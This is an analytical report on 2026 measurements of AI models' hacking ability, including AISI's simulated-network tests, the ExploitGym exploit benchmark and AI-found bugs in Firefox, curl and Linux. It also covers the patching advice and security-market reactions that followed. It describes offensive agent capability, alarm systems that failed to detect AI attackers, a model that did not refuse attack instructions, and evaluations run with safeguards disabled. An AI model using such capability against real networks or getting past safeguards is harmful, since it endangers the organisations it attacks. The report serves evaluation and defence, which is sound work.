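By the end of July, people outside Anthropic and OpenAI had tested parts of CNN's claim that one AI agent might outdo hundreds of human hackers. Simulated attacks on company networks showed how long an agent could keep going, and a set of tests called ExploitGym measured how well models could exploit flaws. The maintainers of Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel learned how good the models were at finding flaws. None of these tests set a model against a team of hackers on the same job, so comparisons with human speed rely mostly on estimates.

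### Hacking challenges and simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured models' hacking skills since 2023. It gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges at several levels of difficulty. Expert tasks typically require at least ten years' experience in security, and no model could complete one before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The expert set was probably small, since a 70-task version of the suite that AISI used in July had only eight expert tasks.

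Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can do this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

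AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack. That estimate is rough, since an earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, had put it at 14 hours. The paper also estimated that the first 22 steps would take only about six of those 14 hours. If that is right, an agent that completes 22 of the 32 steps still has more than half of the work to do before it takes over the network.

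The same paper found that models got further when they could use more tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. At least for undefended networks, this supports the argument Axios made in March that attackers could expand by buying computing power.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), went on to test other models on The Last Ones:

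| Model | Results published | Complete takeovers | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference between three takeovers and six. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed every time, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failures were little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

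AISI also measures models by the length of task, in human expert time, that they would complete 80% of the time. It timed experts on more than a third of its single-skill tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

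Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was. These tasks would take an expert eight to twelve hours, though AISI had only a few human timings for them. Measuring tasks by expert time gives useful evidence of how long a job an agent can persist with and complete, but it does not show that the agent finishes sooner than a person would.

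### The gap to open-weight models

Kramer had told CNN that Chinese models would trail the leading American ones by a few months. AISI tested two Chinese models in July and found they performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

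The next model tested was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once, barely three months after Mythos Preview first did. But it averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, while the best American models now averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also did not refuse when the testers told it to attack. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by the end of July.

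Open-weight models were cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress, so choosing it would not necessarily save an attacker money.

### Networks with alarms

Nobody watches the network in The Last Ones, no security software blocks attacks, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, which left Kramer's forecast about agents replacing human operators largely untested.

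In a more realistic test, AISI had several models attack a copy of its own research platform, which had the same monitoring as the live one. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a five-step route to that data, using less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

A basic commercial alarm system did not detect the agents. A more advanced one flagged some of their behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. A security team that acted on those alerts might have stopped the attack, but AISI was looking for weaknesses to repair and did not measure how quickly a team would have responded.

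*AgentCyberRange* (2026), published in June by the AI safety laboratory Nuwa and its partners, also included some defences. GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, completing 31.7% of the tasks that come after a break-in. The agents sometimes got past a machine's defences, but they left warning signs and struggled with long sequences of steps. Their results varied a lot between runs, which would matter less to a criminal with thousands of possible victims than to a spy with a single target. A breach at the AI company Hugging Face occurred during an OpenAI evaluation that summer, but it was not a controlled test of how agents fare against defenders.

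### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents could turn known flaws into working attacks. It used 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the results give little evidence of how well agents can find flaws themselves.

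Each target contains a secret that an agent can read only by running code with powers it should not have. To succeed, the agent must retrieve the secret within two hours, using the flaw the researchers chose. A separate AI judge reads the record of the attack to check that the agent used that flaw. Each agent had one attempt per flaw, with standard protections such as address randomisation switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attempts with the protections on.

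| Model | Working exploits, out of 898 | Still worked with protections on | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 |

Mythos Preview exploited about one flaw in six, ten times as many as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported an even bigger gap between the two models in its own Firefox test. Opus 4.7, though newer than Opus 4.6, did worse, partly because it often classed a flaw as unexploitable early on and stopped. Protections blocked most of the attacks, but 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits still worked.

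The main scores understate how close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 210 times, against 226 for Mythos Preview, but in 90 of those cases it used a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview did this 69 times. The difference would not matter to an attacker. The models probably discovered some of these other flaws while studying the code, but others may have been old flaws in their training data. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview in the Linux kernel, the hardest group, with 22 successes to 12.

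When Wang and colleagues gave the models six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits near the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about half an hour. This is some of the best evidence for persistence, because extra time helps only an agent that can keep track of a long task.

ExploitGym was not fully independent of the AI developers. University researchers designed it, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among its authors, and Anthropic helped run the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also received extra instructions, and a Claude model was the only judge of its attacks. Human experts checked 58 judgements and found that the Claude judge had wrongly accepted two exploits that used the wrong flaw. Errors at that rate would probably explain only a handful of the 37 exploits that separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

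The researchers had switched off the developers' ordinary safeguards to see what the models could do. With the safeguards back on, OpenAI blocked every attempt GPT-5.5 made. The scores therefore reflect what a vetted customer, or someone who had bypassed the safeguards, could do with the models.

The joint British and American assessment in July included another test of exploitation, ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the same part of Chrome. The best models gained full control on 20 of them on average. Kimi K3 never did, so the open-weight models were further behind in writing complete exploits than Kimi K3's one takeover of The Last Ones might suggest.

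### The cost of a working exploit

ExploitGym's figures make it possible to estimate the cost of a working exploit. Most attempts fail, and somebody has to pay for those too. The expected cost is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per attempt and succeeded 120 times in 898:

$34.55 ÷ (120 ÷ 898) ≈ $259

A buyer would pay for about seven and a half attempts to get one working exploit. Opus 4.6 cost less per attempt but failed so often that each working exploit would cost about $1,303, much more than with the more expensive model.

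Nobody asked human experts to try the same tasks, so any cost comparison needs an assumption. At $100 an hour, an expert would cost more than GPT-5.5 if each exploit took longer than about two hours and 35 minutes. An exploit that took the expert a 40-hour week would cost $4,000, about 15 times as much as the model's. Professional testers had told Anthropic that some of Mythos Preview's exploits would have taken them weeks, but those exploits targeted different flaws.

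Only 21 of GPT-5.5's exploits worked against the protections. If the repeat attempts cost as much on average as the original ones, the total comes to about $1,675 per working exploit, which would pay for nearly 17 hours of the expert's time. At that price the model is no longer clearly cheaper than a person, though it could still be cheap for a difficult exploit.

These are averages across hundreds of flaws, so a buyer who needs to exploit one particular flaw cannot count on success after seven or eight attempts. The model may fail on that flaw every time, and some of the 898 may be impossible for anyone to exploit. A human expert would also fail sometimes, though a good one might save time by skipping the hopeless cases. Retrieving the secret proves that an exploit works, so the buyer doesn't need to pay someone to check it. Reports of newly found flaws do need checking, which turned out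 to be much of the work.

### Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them in a single version of the browser, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Two of the bugs it described in detail were 15 and 20 years old.

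A high rating does not mean an attacker could take over a computer with that bug alone. Mozilla bases the rating mainly on the type of crash a bug causes, and it does not usually build an exploit to find out what an attacker could do with it. Most attacks on Firefox would need several bugs, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mythos Preview repeatedly tried one way through those layers and failed, because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser after human researchers reported similar attacks.

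Mozilla did not give a false-alarm rate. Its early experiments with AI produced too many false alarms to be practical, but its newer system requires the model to write a test that demonstrates each bug, which filters out most speculative reports. Mozilla credited both better models and its own improvements to this system. Its monthly total had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before it announced the Mythos Preview results, so some of the rise in April may have come from improvements to the system and more searching.

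The results for curl, a data-transfer program with billions of copies in phones, cars and televisions, were disappointing by comparison. In May, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from someone who had used Mythos Preview to search curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg wrote in posts including *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

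The report also described about 20 bugs that were not security problems, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". But other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Most of the easy bugs were therefore gone when Mythos Preview searched the code, and it searched only once. The result is good evidence that older tools could find many bugs, but it doesn't provide much evidence about how Mythos Preview would do on a less carefully maintained program.

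By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were better than ever. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them and worried about his colleagues' health. Almost all the flaws were minor, and curl had not published a high-severity one since October 2023. A later AI search produced findings so trivial that the project considered withdrawing from the scheme, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. In October, however, curl moved a release up by several weeks to fix one "rather significant" flaw and 21 lesser ones, as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced.

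The Linux kernel's security team had a similar problem before Mythos Preview was released. The maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), that the team was getting five to ten reports a day by early 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were correct, unlike the AI-written reports of the previous year, and the team had to bring in more people to handle them. Models that anyone could buy probably caused much of this increase.

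Different people were also reporting the same bugs, sometimes on the same day. Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained in May that duplicate reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Under the kernel's new rules, people should treat bugs they find with AI as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers. Tom's Hardware reported that Torvalds saw no point in keeping such bugs secret. The duplicates suggest that defenders will often find the same flaws as attackers who use similar tools.

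By September the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). This figure and Mozilla's show that people had missed these flaws, sometimes for many years, which supports the claim that the models find flaws faster. But the figures do not show how much faster, because neither shows how long human experts would have taken to find the same flaws.

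### False alarms, severity and repairs

Anthropic reported on 22 May that Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the project's first month. Most partners published no details, so outsiders could not check the total. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team made a rare comparison with human testers and thought the model raised fewer false alarms, but gave no figures for this.

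Cloudflare's experience also suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage was in showing that attackers could exploit flaws. Earlier models had found similar individual bugs in the company's code but could not work out how an attacker might combine them. Mythos Preview worked this out and wrote working demonstrations as proof, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*.

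Anthropic's figures for open-source software include findings that the model rated high or critical and that people then checked. About nine in ten of these were real, but only 62% deserved so high a rating, so a maintainer who trusted the ratings would treat more than a third of them as more urgent than they were.

Maintainers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the security firms that Anthropic paid to check them. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers'. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202), which he saw as a reason to doubt the low false-alarm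 rate. But some withdrawn findings may have been real bugs that maintainers did not regard as security problems, as happened at curl.

British officials had the same difficulty when they used AI to search public government code. Teams from nine organisations found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, the UK government reported. That is about £32 each, excluding the cost of having people check them. Some were already known, or were harmless because of another safeguard. In AISI's trial on its own platform, asking a model to read the source code was the easiest way to start and produced the most "critical" reports, but it took the most human time because only experienced engineers could tell which reports were important.

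Repairs took even longer. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. But most of the serious bugs it had reported were still unpatched, so if the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it could miss patches released without an announcement. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

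The backlog kept growing after the spring. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source vulnerabilities of all severities and knew of patches for 97, according to figures passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled to about one in eight, but the number without one had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

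## Advice, products and share prices, February to August 2026

Software makers had a backlog of reported flaws they had not yet patched, and many of their customers had been behind on installing finished patches since before anyone had heard of Mythos. A patch protects only the organisations that install it, and most of the advice that followed the April announcements was about catching up. Security vendors offered products to customers who could not patch in time, while investors tried to work out whether AI would ruin or enrich those vendors.

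### Emergency advice

The SANS Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, responded first. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they and two partner groups released a free briefing called *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. According to the SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 people contributed to it and more than 250 security chiefs reviewed it in a single weekend. It gives security chiefs a risk register, 11 priority actions and a framework for briefing a company's board.

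The publishers announced that AI was cutting the time needed to exploit a flaw from weeks to hours. That matched some of the exploits Anthropic had described, but nobody had shown that it was true of flaws in general. The publishers collected experienced people's opinions over a weekend, which left no time to test whether the advice worked. A security chief with a worried board could still use the advice at once.

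On 1 May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published Ollie Whitehouse's warning of a "patch wave". Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that organisations should first patch whatever can be reached from the internet, then their cloud services, and then the machines on their own premises. They should switch on automatic updates where they can, preferably "hot" patches that install without interrupting the service. Otherwise they should plan for more frequent updates and accept some disruption. Whitehouse blamed the coming wave on technical debt, the shortcuts and neglected code that software makers had never fixed.

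Some old systems no longer receive patches. The NCSC wanted organisations to replace these if they could not bring them back under support, and The Record reported the agency's warning that some might no longer be viable. A hospital with an expensive scanner that runs on an unsupported operating system would find this much harder than installing an update.

Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warned that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would be many months behind the best models. One of its reasons, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, was that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. If the agency had AISLE's experiment in mind, it overstated the result, because AISLE had shown the models which code to examine. The AI Security Institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month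 gap supports the warning better. Many organisations would need longer than that to replace an old system.

On 22 June the heads of six agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued a joint statement addressed to executives and boards. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They did not say what evidence the timeline rested on. They asked leaders to take five actions:

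1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with systems whose makers no longer support them.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication.
5. Rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies said these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Security professionals had recommended all five for years. Sceptics who thought most organisations had more basic problems than Mythos Preview could have endorsed the same list. The first and fourth actions would have stopped the winter's firewall break-ins.

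The newer part of the statement was the advice to use AI for defence, for example to find flaws earlier and watch for unusual behaviour. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC warned that a company using AI this way might leak confidential code to the model's operator or give the model too much access to live systems. It also wanted people to check the findings, which takes time from the staff who also install the patches.

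### Which flaws can wait

The American government changed its rules as well as its advice. On 10 June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to sort flaws by risk, repair the worst quickly and put off the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, whether the exploit gives control of the system, and whether anyone is already using it. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must repair it within three days and check whether an intruder got in before the patch.

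Allowing agencies to delay some repairs was as important as the deadline. CISA analysed the flaws at one large agency and found that only 1% needed repair within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, hoped that delaying the less risky repairs would free staff for the urgent ones.

British figures for 2025 support this approach. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers that year. CISA added about 400 to its list of flaws under attack, around 40 of which were first exploited as zero-days. That is about one addition for every hundred vulnerabilities published, so an organisation that could pick out the flaws attackers use would avoid a great deal of work.

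But that proportion partly reflects how hard exploits used to be to write. If a model can produce one for a few hundred dollars, attackers may start using flaws they used to ignore, and an organisation that relies on past experience could put off the wrong repairs. Exploitation was already increasing. Rapid7, a security vendor, counted 146 newly published flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

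Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws and now works at the security company runZero, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the law firm Wiley pointed out a gap in CISA's guidance, which did not cover flaws that have no patch. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines, so it is not yet known whether they can. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave its suppliers the same date to adopt matching rules.

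### Why repair became the bottleneck

Verizon's data, which predate Mythos Preview, show that organisations were already repairing a smaller share of flaws, and more slowly, before the spring. They fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list that Verizon studied in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time for a full repair rose by 11 days to 43. Verizon attributed this to the growing number of flaws, Help Net Security reported.

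The security company Qualys supplied much of the data behind these figures, more than a billion repair records collected over four years. Each record covered one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reported that such cases involving flaws on CISA's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. In 2025, 35% of them were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024.

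The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing the case stayed at nine days. Organisations closed more cases than in any earlier year, but they also had many more to close. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer partly because it measures the time to full repair, when every affected machine has been fixed. The hospital might fix the file-transfer program on its main server within nine days but need several more weeks to find the copy in the other building.

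The best organisations worked out which flaws attackers were likely to use and patched them before CISA listed them. Across Qualys' data, defenders patched 63.7 million cases before listing in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of cases grew by 78%, so the share patched before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on how fast people can work when they have to assess each flaw, get approval and wait for a suitable time to install the patch. Abbasi concluded that extra staff would not close the gap and that companies needed automatic repair. Qualys sells products for this, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Some of the growth in cases could also come from Qualys gaining customers or from CISA listing flaws in more widely used products. Still, the falling share of full repairs is hard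 to dismiss, and the AI-assisted searches of 2026 were about to find thousands more flaws.

### The patch gap in days

Suppose the file-transfer company releases its patch on day 0 and the hospital learns that day that it needs the patch. At Verizon's median pace, the hospital finishes installing it on day 43. The length of the hospital's patch gap then depends on when the first working exploit appeared.

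Among flaws that attackers exploited, Google's researchers found that exploitation came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018. By 2024 the average was one day before the patch, and in 2025 it was an estimated seven days before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7 instead measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws, and found that the median had fallen from 8.5 days to five.

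The table applies these figures to the hospital and adds a case in which an AI agent produces an exploit 12 hours after the patch. The last column shows what would happen if the hospital met CISA's three-day deadline instead.

| First working exploit | Days exposed if repair ends on day 43 | Days exposed if repair ends on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days after the patch | 38 | 0 |
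| 12 hours after the patch | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 days before the patch | 50 | 10 |

If exploits arrive after 12 hours instead of five days, the slow hospital is exposed for 42.5 days instead of 38, about 12% longer. The fast hospital goes from no exposure to two and a half days. Faster exploits therefore make the biggest relative difference to careful organisations that used to patch in time. Slow organisations can still gain far more by patching faster than they lose to faster attackers.

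The hospital depends on its other defences during the seven days before the patch exists. Paul Chichester of the NCSC made a similar point about systems that never get a patch. "We can't patch everything", he said, as quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, and he expected network design to matter more.

These examples combine averages and medians from different sets of flaws, so they do not describe a typical flaw. Averages and medians can differ widely. Rapid7's median was five days, but its mean was 28.5 because some flaws took much longer to reach the list. Being exposed for 50 days also does not mean being attacked in that time.

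The number of flaws matters as well as the days. Verizon's median organisation had 16 flaws on CISA's list to repair in 2025. If each takes 43 days and they arrive evenly through the year, the average number open at any moment is:

16 × 43 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.9

If AI doubles the number of flaws that attackers use and each repair still takes as long, the organisation will have almost four unrepaired at a time, up from 1.9. To get back to 1.9, it would have to finish each repair in about 21 days while handling twice as many.

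### When a patch does the damage

Patching faster leaves less time for testing. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike had meant the update to help its software recognise attacks, not to repair a flaw, but a bad patch that installs automatically everywhere at once could cause the same kind of failure. Hurried patching came under suspicion again during the technology outages of November 2026.

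Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is during testing. Suppose one patch in 50 would stop the hospital's laboratory system for a day, five days of testing would catch the fault, and a ransomware attack would stop the system for 30 days. If the hospital installs the patch untested, it loses 1/50 of a day on average. If it waits, its average loss is 30 days multiplied by the chance of an attack during those five days. The expected downtime is the same either way when that chance is one in 1,500.

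With these invented numbers, the hospital should install the patch at once if criminals are already exploiting the flaw and can reach the server from the internet, because the chance of an attack is then probably well above one in 1,500. For a flaw on a machine deep inside the network, it should probably test the patch first. CISA's four criteria lead to much the same decisions. A hospital can also reduce the risk from a bad patch by installing it on a few machines that matter less and watching them for some hours before updating the rest.

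### Cato's Agentic Threat Prevention

Security vendors offered customers who could not patch in time software that stops an intruder from getting any further. On 3 August Cato Networks launched Agentic Threat Prevention, which uses AI agents to predict an attacker's next steps and block them. It went with the company's existing service for newly published flaws, the subject of the 45-minute claim. In March Cato had described agents for blocking attacks, but the new product was meant to adapt the defences to each customer.

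In its press release, Cato Networks (2026) stated as fact that AI attackers were scanning millions of networks at once, writing exploits within hours and attacking thousands of targets in parallel without human oversight, but it cited no cases. An analyst at the market research firm IDC added that a whole attack could take less time than investigating an alert. Attacks that fast would be a reason to want automatic protection, but the analyst's comment is not evidence that Cato's product provides it. Cato did not disclose the product's price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks launches Agentic Threat Prevention to counter AI-assisted attacks* (2026).

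A week later, two Cato employees explained how the product works in *Defeating the Agentic Attacker* (Waizel and Mittelman, 2026). They write that Cato's researchers create the rules in advance, and AI agents decide when to apply them to a particular machine. The hospital's file-transfer server might explore the internal network during routine maintenance, or contact an unfamiliar outside address for an innocent reason. If it did both, the agents could treat the two events as parts of one attack and stop the server from connecting to other machines in the ways intruders usually do, while letting it carry on with its other work.

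Waizel and Mittelman demonstrated this against an attack agent that Cato had built. The agent exploited a flaw in a public-facing server, explored the network, gained higher privileges and began trying to take control of the domain, the system that manages every account. Cato's software recognised the attack and blocked it before the agent got full control. In an earlier Cato experiment, an attack agent given a single instruction went from outside the network to administrator in as little as 40 minutes. By comparison, Kutscher reported that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days.

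Cato's demonstration shows that its software can interrupt an attack, and the mechanism is plausible. The AI Security Institute's test on its own platform produced alerts, which suggests that agents leave signs such a product can act on. But Cato designed the attacker, the network and the defence, and it published only one scenario. The agent also broke into the first server before the software stopped it, so a real customer would still have had a breach to deal with.

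The attack might have failed even without the defence. Cato gave only the best time for its earlier experiment, not how often the agent succeeded. Even Mythos Preview had failed in most of its first attempts on the undefended British test network. If Cato's agent succeeds half the time without any defence, a single failure would have a 50% chance of happening even if the defence did nothing. Ten failures in a row would be much more convincing, because the chance of that would be only about one in a thousand.

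Outside testers could settle this by running the same attacks many times with the protection on and off. They should choose the attacks themselves, and some of their agents should know how the product works, since real attackers can buy and study it. They would also need to include machines whose traffic bypasses Cato's network.

Such a test would also have to count false alarms, which Waizel and Mittelman did not report. If the software wrongly restricted one machine in a thousand each day, a company with 10,000 machines would have ten employees or services interrupted daily. In a hospital, one of those machines might be carrying laboratory results. Customers who got tired of these interruptions would weaken the rules, making attacks easier than in the demonstration.

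### Three falls in share prices

Investors had begun to worry about AI's effect on security vendors before the Mythos leak. On 20 February Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, which searches a company's source code for flaws and suggests fixes for people to review. An AI developer was now selling a competitor to existing code-checking programs, which, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026), usually compare code with a database of rules.

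Security shares began to fall within minutes of the announcement, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that JFrog, which helps companies manage their software components, lost nearly 25% that day. Shares kept falling on the next trading day, 23 February, and a fund that tracks the sector reached its lowest level since November 2023. By 24 February CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17% in four days.

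Shares fell again on 27 March, after the leak, and on 9 April, two days after the Glasswing announcement. The table shows the falls on the three days for which the press published figures for individual companies. The February figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026) and B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026), and the April figures from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. A dash means these articles gave no figure.

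| Company | 20 February | 23 February | 9 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Nearly 8% | Nearly 10% | 7.5% |
| Okta | More than 9% | More than 6% | – |
| Zscaler | – | Nearly 10% | 11.4% |
| Cloudflare | – | More than 9% | 8.6% |
| SentinelOne | – | More than 4% | 5.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | – | 3% | 3.9% |

Investors sold shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks on 9 April, even though both companies had early access to Mythos Preview and the wider stock market rose. Shares in Snowflake and ServiceNow, which mainly sell other kinds of business software, also fell, by 11.8% and 7.9%. Some of the selling was therefore probably due to fear that AI would replace software in general.

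### Rival or source of demand

Investors who sold were treating AI developers as rivals to the security vendors. If a model can find and repair flaws before a program ships, customers may need less protection afterwards, and they may buy what they still need from Anthropic or OpenAI. This was a reasonable worry about companies that sell code-checking tools. It was a weaker reason to sell shares in CrowdStrike, whose software looks for intruders on customers' machines, or Okta, which manages employee logins, because Claude Code Security did neither job. Analysts at Barclays said the product did not compete with any company they covered and called the sell-off "incongruent".

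Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called the market's reaction both accurate and overreaching. That seems fair, because JFrog's shares fell much further than the others, which suggests that investors could tell some of the companies apart even while selling all of them.

The opposite view is that AI creates demand for security products. More flaws and faster attackers frighten customers, and companies that use AI agents need to control what those agents can do. Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks took this view when the company reported results for the quarter that ended in April, saying that recent AI advances had "increased the level of urgency around cybersecurity".

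The results were less dramatic. Palo Alto Networks reported that quarterly revenue had grown by 31% to $3.0 billion, but $388 million of this came from two companies it had acquired, CyberArk and Chronosphere. Without them, growth was about 14%. Zscaler, which checks traffic between employees and the applications they use, reported that the yearly value of its subscriptions had grown by 25%, or 21% excluding an acquisition. Both quarters ended only weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, too soon for many customers to have signed new contracts because of it.

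Share prices recovered unevenly. Zscaler's shares fell in late May because its forecast disappointed investors, even though its revenue and profit had beaten analysts' estimates, according to *Zscaler stock falls on guidance despite strong AI security momentum*. CrowdStrike's shares more than made up their losses, so any investor who sold in February, expecting AI to replace the company, missed the recovery. By 4 December they had risen 133% since the start of the year, according to CFi.CN's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026).

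CrowdStrike's results for the quarter to 31 October are the best test of the two readings, because customers had had six months to react by then. Revenue grew by 28% to $1.58 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). The company added a record $419 million of annual recurring revenue, 58% more than in the same quarter of 2025, so customers were not abandoning it for AI models.

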